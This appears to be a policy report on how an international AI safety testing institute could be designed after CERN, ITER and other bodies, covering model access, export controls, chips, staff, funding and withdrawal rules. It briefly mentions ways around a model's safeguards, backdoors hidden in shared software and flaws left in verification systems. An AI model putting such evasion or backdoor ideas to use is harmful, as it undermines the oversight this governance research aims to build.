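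The proposals deal with this in different ways. The joint laboratory fails if either country refuses to join, while the bridge-power partnership needs neither. MAIRI would start with American allies, and its commitment to democratic values would make it difficult to admit China later. Ho and colleagues expected the Safety Project to start small and grow, but when discussing a body to set standards, they warned that a group of like-minded countries, though able to make decisions more easily, might find it harder to recruit others later.

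CERN began without the United States or the Soviet Union as members, but worked with scientists from both. An AI safety laboratory could probably begin without the United States or China and work with scientists from both in the same way, at least for research on general methods or open-weight models. Many strong Chinese models are open-weight, so the laboratory could study them without the Chinese government's permission. The best American models are closed, so its research would depend more on American cooperation than on Chinese cooperation, even if the United States never became a member.

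China's absence would matter more when the laboratory tried to influence developers. Chinese companies and regulators would have less reason to adopt tests that foreigners had designed without them, and might suspect that the tests served American companies. The laboratory could reduce this problem by inviting Chinese scientists to help design its tests before their government joined. Physicists from the Soviet bloc worked at CERN for decades while their governments were not members, though they did not need access to a rival country's commercial secrets.

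### The developers' models and staff

Ho and colleagues, like Chatham House, regard getting access to models as a serious obstacle. Researchers with enough access could copy a model, train an imitation on its answers or learn how its developer made it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse access, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. A laboratory with staff from many countries would worry companies more than a national institute does.

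In response, Ho and colleagues propose matching access to the task. Researchers can design many tests using a model over the internet, as customers do, without holding a copy. Those who study a model's internal workings need a copy, but often not of the latest model. The laboratory could also divide information between teams and limit its membership.

This answer has become stronger in one respect since 2023, because open Chinese models now trail closed ones by months rather than years on AISI's cyber tests. Researchers who need their own copy of a model can therefore study a fairly capable one. But testing the most harmful things the newest models can do still requires special help from the developer, because ordinary customers can't switch off the safeguards as AISI did. An international laboratory would depend on the developer's goodwill or a law to get that help.

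Chatham House compares this with the aerospace industry, where companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. Governments could impose a similar duty on AI developers, and an international body might then negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them. The countries where the developers are based would have to impose the duty. A council of governments that didn't include the United States could vote for access to a closed American model, but the vote would not oblige the company to provide it.

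Moving safety researchers into a new institution could also do harm. They may understand a model better when they work beside the people building it, and a company that loses its safety staff may make worse decisions. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, so that researchers could advise the project without leaving their companies. These researchers would, however, have a conflict of interest when the project tested their employer's work.

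Chatham House also warns that large companies could capture the laboratory, and sees CERN's council of many equal members as a possible safeguard. That council can stop one state from dominating, but CERN has never had to judge the products of companies that also supply its main research material. An AI laboratory would need its own rules on who may test which model and whether a developer can delay or edit the results.

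Lower pay may be a smaller obstacle to recruitment than it seems. AISI has attracted technical staff for less than companies offer, though probably in part because it has early access to new models. Chatham House warns that a public laboratory working some way behind the frontier would be less appealing. A laboratory that built its own models could give researchers full access to them, but their findings might not apply to a company's model with different training and safeguards, and the laboratory would still need the company's permission to check.

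The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institution with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, which would largely avoid these difficulties. The scholars would develop concepts for governing AI, much as researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability for nuclear weapons. This work needs few computers and probably no access to unreleased models, so a dispute between governments would do little to disrupt it. But it could not determine whether a particular new model is dangerous.

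## Which protections would carry over to AI safety research

An institute that tests new AI models needs staff, money, computers and the models themselves, and governments can interrupt its supply of each. CERN, the fusion project ITER and similar organisations have faced comparable interruptions, so their records give some idea of which protections are worth copying.

| Case | Staff | Money | Equipment | Information | Membership |
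|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia, 2022–2024 | Stopped, except for people who found jobs elsewhere | Stopped; member states paid instead | Stopped | Published results only | Russia was an observer; its agreement lapsed |
| ITER and Russia, since 2022 | No known losses | Mostly in kind; cash unclear | Continued, with more bureaucracy | Continued, within export laws | Continued |
| EMBL and Brexit | Continued | Dues continued; EU grants less certain | No known losses | No known losses | Continued |
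| CGIAR and the American cuts of 2025 | Unclear | Fell sharply at CIMMYT | Unclear | No known losses | Continued |
| IIASA and the United States, 1980s | No known ban | American payments fell | Hardly relevant | Continued | Continued through another academy |
| SESAME, Iran and Israel | Some visitors stayed away | Iran could not pay | Continued | No known losses | Continued |
| Moscow science centre and Russia, 2010–2015 | Projects in Russia ended | Funders stayed | Lost its premises | Records went to Russian archives | The host left |
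| Kyiv science centre and the United States, 2026 | Unclear | A main funder withdrew | Unclear | Unclear | The United States decided to leave |
| ESO and Chile, 1990s | Accreditation problems | Continued | Construction halted; customs problems | No known losses | Chile was not a member |
| SKAO, Australia and China, 2020–2024 | No known losses | No known losses | No known losses | No known losses | China joined during the dispute |
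| Chinese telescopes in Chile and Argentina, 2025–2026 | Projects stopped | Projects stopped | Argentina seized parts | Projects stopped | No treaty membership |
| AISI and the United States, 2026 | Continued | Continued | Continued | Interrupted | No members |

The contrast between ITER and CERN is the most useful because both had to respond to Russia's war in Ukraine, and many of the same European governments were involved. Russia was a full member of ITER, whose treaty has no expulsion clause, and it made parts that the reactor needed. At CERN it was an observer whose agreement was about to expire, and the other participants could replace most of what it supplied. Full membership also helped Britain at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), and Iran and Israel at SESAME. But it doesn't prevent a state from choosing to leave, as Russia did at the Moscow science centre despite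 being a founding party.

The contrast between ITER and the Moscow centre suggests that making withdrawal expensive helps keep members in. It does less to protect the organisation's budget, since Congress cut nearly all of the American contribution to ITER in 2008 while the United States remained a member.

ITER's members had a reason to tolerate each other because some parts came from only one member. This protection works only if the government that could stop the project wants the finished machine. Argentina's government, for example, halted a radio telescope that was 90 per cent complete, although Chinese partners had helped to build it and Argentine astronomers badly wanted it.

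Having several sites and many funders limited the damage from disputes. ICARDA lost its research station near Aleppo but saved most of its seeds, and the Moscow centre could move to Kazakhstan. CERN's members easily covered Russia's payments because these were small.

Legal immunity in the host country was less closely tied to continuity. It did not keep Chilean police off the European Southern Observatory's mountain, and in most of the other disputes nobody tried to enter the organisation's buildings. A treaty did not guarantee continuity for the Moscow centre, and American universities have run telescopes in Chile for decades without one. Having academies as members helped IIASA keep both superpowers involved, but it did not stop the European federation of academies from suspending its Russian member.

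A dozen cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. ITER has full membership, an expensive exit and irreplaceable parts, so its record doesn't show which of them mattered most, or whether the billions already spent mattered more. Several disputes were mild, and the table omits proposed institutes that were never founded because governments quarrelled. The cases are better evidence of how a protection works than of how often it works. CERN's record, for example, shows how the voting rule saved the agreement with Dubna.

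### Information: whose orders the developer obeys

An AI safety institute would mostly study models that belong to companies, and those companies have to obey their own governments.

The American government used this power on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the flaw minor. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test those safeguards before the launch, but the order as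 Anthropic described it made no exception for allied governments.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by an American law firm, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls can apply within the United States because American law may treat showing restricted technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". They can also cover indirect use, such as when a company's internal software sends requests to the model.

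The restrictions lasted 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department eased some of them on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model, but Anthropic complied without waiting for an answer, so those questions did not help its users. OpenAI, under pressure from the same administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the government had approved.

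An international institute in Geneva that had been testing Fable 5 that evening would also have lost access to the model, because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Rules barring Swiss police from entering the institute's offices or reading its files would not have prevented this.

The institute could protect itself by keeping its own copy of a model. The wording that protects EMBL's archives would probably cover a model's trained parameters. But a government that knows it could never recover a copy has a good reason not to let one leave. Theft is another concern. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is the level needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. An institute with staff from a dozen countries would have to be more secure than those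 companies were then before they would trust it with their best models.

Information the institute produces is easier to protect, because the institute could publish its general methods and most of its findings, as CERN does. But during a dispute, governments would most want the results it had to withhold, such as ways to use a model in an attack.

### Equipment: chips and the cost of computing

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States restricts Chinese access to the most advanced chips explicitly to preserve its lead in AI. Such controls are effective because few companies can make the chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each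 of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

An institute would still be safer from an export ban on chips than from one on models, because it would own the chips once they arrived. But it would need new chips every few years, and the exporting country would have the same power over it each time. ITER's members, by contrast, lose influence as they deliver their parts. They also depend on one another, whereas in AI most countries depend on a few suppliers.

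A host country's exemptions don't bind the countries that export chips, so it would be more useful for chip-exporting members to promise to license all chip sales to the institute. The founders would also have to leave out ITER's rule that members don't have to transfer anything their export laws forbid.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a wider agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. Each chip would have a registered identity, and auditors would carry out random checks on its location. An institute in a country that met the standard could count on its supply of chips. But later versions might build controls into the chips, and the institute would then also have to worry about controls on computers it already owned.

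How exposed an institute would be depends on its cost. The same paper estimated in 2024 that, if trends at the time continued, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. CERN's members contribute 1.23 billion Swiss francs a year, or about $1.56 billion at the exchange rate implied by Swissinfo's figure of $19 billion for CERN's proposed 15-billion-franc collider. An investment of $200 billion would pay those contributions for almost 130 years.

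The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European laboratory would cost tens of billions of euros because even catching up would be expensive. In *CERN for AI*, a paper from the same think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in Europe's eight public supercomputers, mostly of an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Europe also relied on American companies for cloud computing, so an institute that rented its computers would face a problem like EMBL's dependence on the German X-ray source in Hamburg.

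Testing models costs far less than building them. AISI's budget of about £66 million is well under a tenth of what CERN's members pay, and twenty middle-sized countries could fund an equivalent budget for a little over £3 million each. Research on how large models work internally needs more computing power than testing does, but it can often use open-weight models and chips that are a generation old. A safety institute could therefore copy CERN's system of yearly contributions without matching the spending of AI companies, as long as it didn't try to build frontier models.

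### Staff: visas and salaries

An AI institute could expect the usual host-country terms, which protect entry for permanent staff better than for visitors. This would be inconvenient if the institute brought in specialists from universities and companies for a few months at a time.

The June directive shows how a government can exclude foreigners without refusing them a visa. Anthropic's foreign employees could stay in the country and keep their jobs, but they could not use two of the company's models. Greenberg Traurig observes that Anthropic switched its models off altogether instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. An international institute would also find such an order very hard to follow. If only the American members of a testing team could use a model, their colleagues could hardly check the results or sign a joint report.

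Pay would be a bigger problem than at CERN. Juijn and colleagues report that 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13 per cent leave for the United States. They add that companies like Google DeepMind offer the best researchers shares worth millions of dollars. Exempting salaries from national income tax, as Spain does for EMBL's staff, could raise researchers' take-home pay, but not enough to match such offers.

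If early access to models is part of what attracts people to AISI, an institute that lost access for a year in a dispute might also lose some of its staff, even if no government had interfered with their visas or pay.

### Money: how much one funder provides

One measure of an organisation's dependence on its largest funder is how much more the other members would have to pay to replace its contribution if it left. If the funder provides a share *s* of the budget, the others' payments would have to rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Germany provides 20.4 per cent of CERN's contributions, so the other members would have to pay 26 per cent more if it left. At ITER, where Europe provides 45.5 per cent, the others would have to pay 83 per cent more. The United States once provided 72 per cent of the project money at the Kyiv science centre, and the other funders would have had to pay about three and a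 half times as much as before to replace it.

Founders of an AI institute could cap each member's share of the budget, at 15 per cent for example. If one member then left, the others would have to raise their contributions by less than 18 per cent to replace the lost money. But if the United States joined, a cap based on what smaller members can match would make the institute smaller, because the United States could easily afford to pay more. The cap might also give the US government less reason to care whether the institute succeeded.

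Regular contributions cover regular costs, but not always large new equipment. In May 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, named the European Union and the United States as possible partners in paying for the next collider, according to Portfolio's *Budapesten jelentették be, hogy új tudományos szupereszközt építenének* (2026). An AI institute would need new chips every few years, and if it depended on a special American grant each time, it would have the same weakness.

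### Membership: who can leave and who can be expelled

SKAO's members cannot give notice of withdrawal for ten years, which suits a telescope that takes most of a decade to build. Governments would probably refuse to commit to an AI institute for that long, because nobody knows what it would be testing by then. They might accept a five-year minimum with a long notice period.

A long notice period is riskier for an AI safety institute than for an organisation that runs telescopes, because a departing state could spend its last months collecting the institute's most sensitive results, and it would keep what it had learned. The institute could stop sharing new secrets with the state once the state gave notice, but the state would still be paying and would reasonably ask what it was paying for. One compromise would be to exclude the state only from work on dangerous AI abilities and let it keep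 its vote and its access to other research.

ITER has no expulsion clause, but an AI institute would almost certainly need one, because a member might steal a model or secretly weaken the institute's tests. The treaty would need to list these offences as grounds for suspension, or the council would have to argue about whether a general duty covered them. Whether to include wars and other conduct outside the institute is a political choice. Leaving them out would protect continuity but would oblige members to keep working with a state that had attacked one of them.

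### What rivals could study together

These problems are worst when rivals share dangerous information, so the choice of research topics matters as much as the legal clauses. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio, examine what could go wrong when countries such as the United States and China work together on AI safety. They identify four risks:

- The research could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
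- It could help a rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- A rival could use the cooperation to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Safety work can easily increase capability. Training models on people's judgements of their answers made the models both better behaved and more useful. Asking a model to think step by step helps testers find the limits of what it can do, and developers have since built the same instruction into products. A government that shares its best testing methods may therefore help a rival get more out of the rival's own models.

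Bucknall and colleagues assess proposed areas of cooperation against the four risks. They find verification and shared protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the latter two. The risks also vary a lot within each area.

| Area | Safer topics | Topics likely to leak secrets or capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim that every side already knows about, such as how much computing a training run used | Methods that require details of chip designs or visits to secure data centres |
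| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; criteria for judging companies' safety policies | Detailed national security practices |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests; systems that monitor AI agents | Shared computers that a partner could misuse or tamper with |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias and false content; tests in several languages; the theory of measurement | Tests for cyber or biological weapons; methods for bringing out a model's full abilities |

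The Cold War offers some support for this ranking. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The later Open Skies Treaty let states fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm how much computing power a company had used without showing them the model.

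Verification carries some risk, because a country could help design a checking system and leave in a flaw that later allowed it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find faults. The more familiar weakness of protocols is that governments and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.

The researchers based the ranking on their own judgement and did not measure how much information any real project leaked. They also left the benefits of each area for later work, and these vary. Governments want evaluations because they need to know whether a new model is dangerous, but a method for verifying limits on computing power is of little use until somebody agrees to limits. Governments may therefore be least eager to fund the safest topics.

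American and Chinese AI safety researchers already work together without a treaty. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers in the field, measured by co-authored papers, although most American papers have no foreign author. This suggests a new institute would help most where informal cooperation is difficult, such as in building shared equipment that both countries trust. Bucknall and colleagues propose building a joint computing cluster and testing verification methods on it. The cluster would be useful even if the members shared no models, but each would have to trust the others not to tamper with it.

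If AISI took up the verification research that Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend, an allied group could evaluate unreleased models while a broader group that included China worked on verification. Separating the groups would keep the most sensitive information away from rivals and make a dispute over access to models less likely to stop the verification work.

### An institute in three countries

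Suppose that twelve states found an AI safety institute by treaty, with headquarters in Switzerland and equal computing centres in Switzerland, Canada and Japan. Juijn and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with most of the researchers at one site and computers at one to five others. The United States pays 30 per cent of the institute's annual budget of €200 million. In March 2031 the United States orders its companies to withhold new models from foreigners, stops exports of advanced chips to Switzerland and gives notice that it is leaving the institute.

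The Swiss host-country agreement would not affect the order on models. It would protect any copies already on the institute's own computers, unless the institute had agreed to return them on request. Researchers could also keep studying open-weight models, but they would lose access to the newest closed ones, so they could no longer warn anyone before a release.

Having three sites would considerably reduce the harm if chip deliveries to one of them stopped. If the institute normally replaced a fifth of its chips each year, the Swiss centre would have three fifths of its capacity left after two years without deliveries. The Canadian and Japanese centres would keep all of theirs, so the institute would still have 87 per cent of its total capacity, and staff in Switzerland could use the other centres' computers remotely. If the United States banned sales to the whole institute, all three centres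 would lose capacity, and only a promise from chip-exporting members to license sales would help. The United States could break that promise, but Japan, which makes some of the machines and materials for chip factories, might keep it.

CERN's rule that a departing member pays until the end of the following financial year would do the most to protect the institute's funding. The American contributions would continue for another 21 months, until December 2032, totalling about €105 million. The Moscow centre's rule of six months' notice would give the institute at most €30 million. Once the American contributions ended, the other eleven members would have to increase their payments by 43 per cent or accept a budget of €140 million.

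The United States would remain bound by all its treaty commitments, not only its financial ones, during the 21-month notice period. If the treaty required members to license chip exports, refusing to do so in that period would be a breach. The institute could take the United States to arbitration, but it could not force it to pay or to let the chips through.

### What a duty of access would have changed in 2026

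The most valuable clause for a testing institute would require each member to ensure that developers on its territory gave the institute access to a frontier model at least 30 days before release. The clause, which no scientific organisation has needed before, would also bar members from asking developers to withhold that access.

If such a treaty had bound the United States and Britain in September 2026, AISI would have had a legal claim to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 by early August. The American government would have been responsible whether the White House or Anthropic had decided to leave AISI out. The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic would itself have been a breach.

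A duty on the government would not automatically bind the companies. American courts often won't enforce a treaty against a private company until Congress has passed a law to carry it out, so AISI would have needed such a law as well. AISI would also have needed a narrow exception for national security, because the White House could easily have justified its request under one as broad as that in EMBL's agreement with Spain.

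An American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing a model, and that reason suggests a better exception. The treaty could give the home government's agencies a fixed head start of perhaps ten days, after which the institute would get the model even if the review was unfinished. Washington would get most of what it said it wanted, and AISI would still have about three weeks for its tests.

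Arbitration would have been too slow to help, since states usually take longer to appoint arbitrators than Washington took to reverse its request. The treaty's main effect would have been to make officials and company lawyers hesitate before leaving AISI out. If they left it out anyway, Britain could have complained of a specific breach instead of relying on a minister's lobbying. The complaint might still have failed, because a government that believes its security is at stake may be willing to break a treaty.

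The June directive would have been a harder case than the September request, because it was a legal order that Anthropic had to obey. To override it, Congress would have had to exempt the institute's staff from export controls whatever their nationality. Congress could conceivably do that if the members were a small group of allies. If China were a member, the exemption would give Chinese researchers access to models that the American government had forbidden Anthropic's own foreign employees to use.
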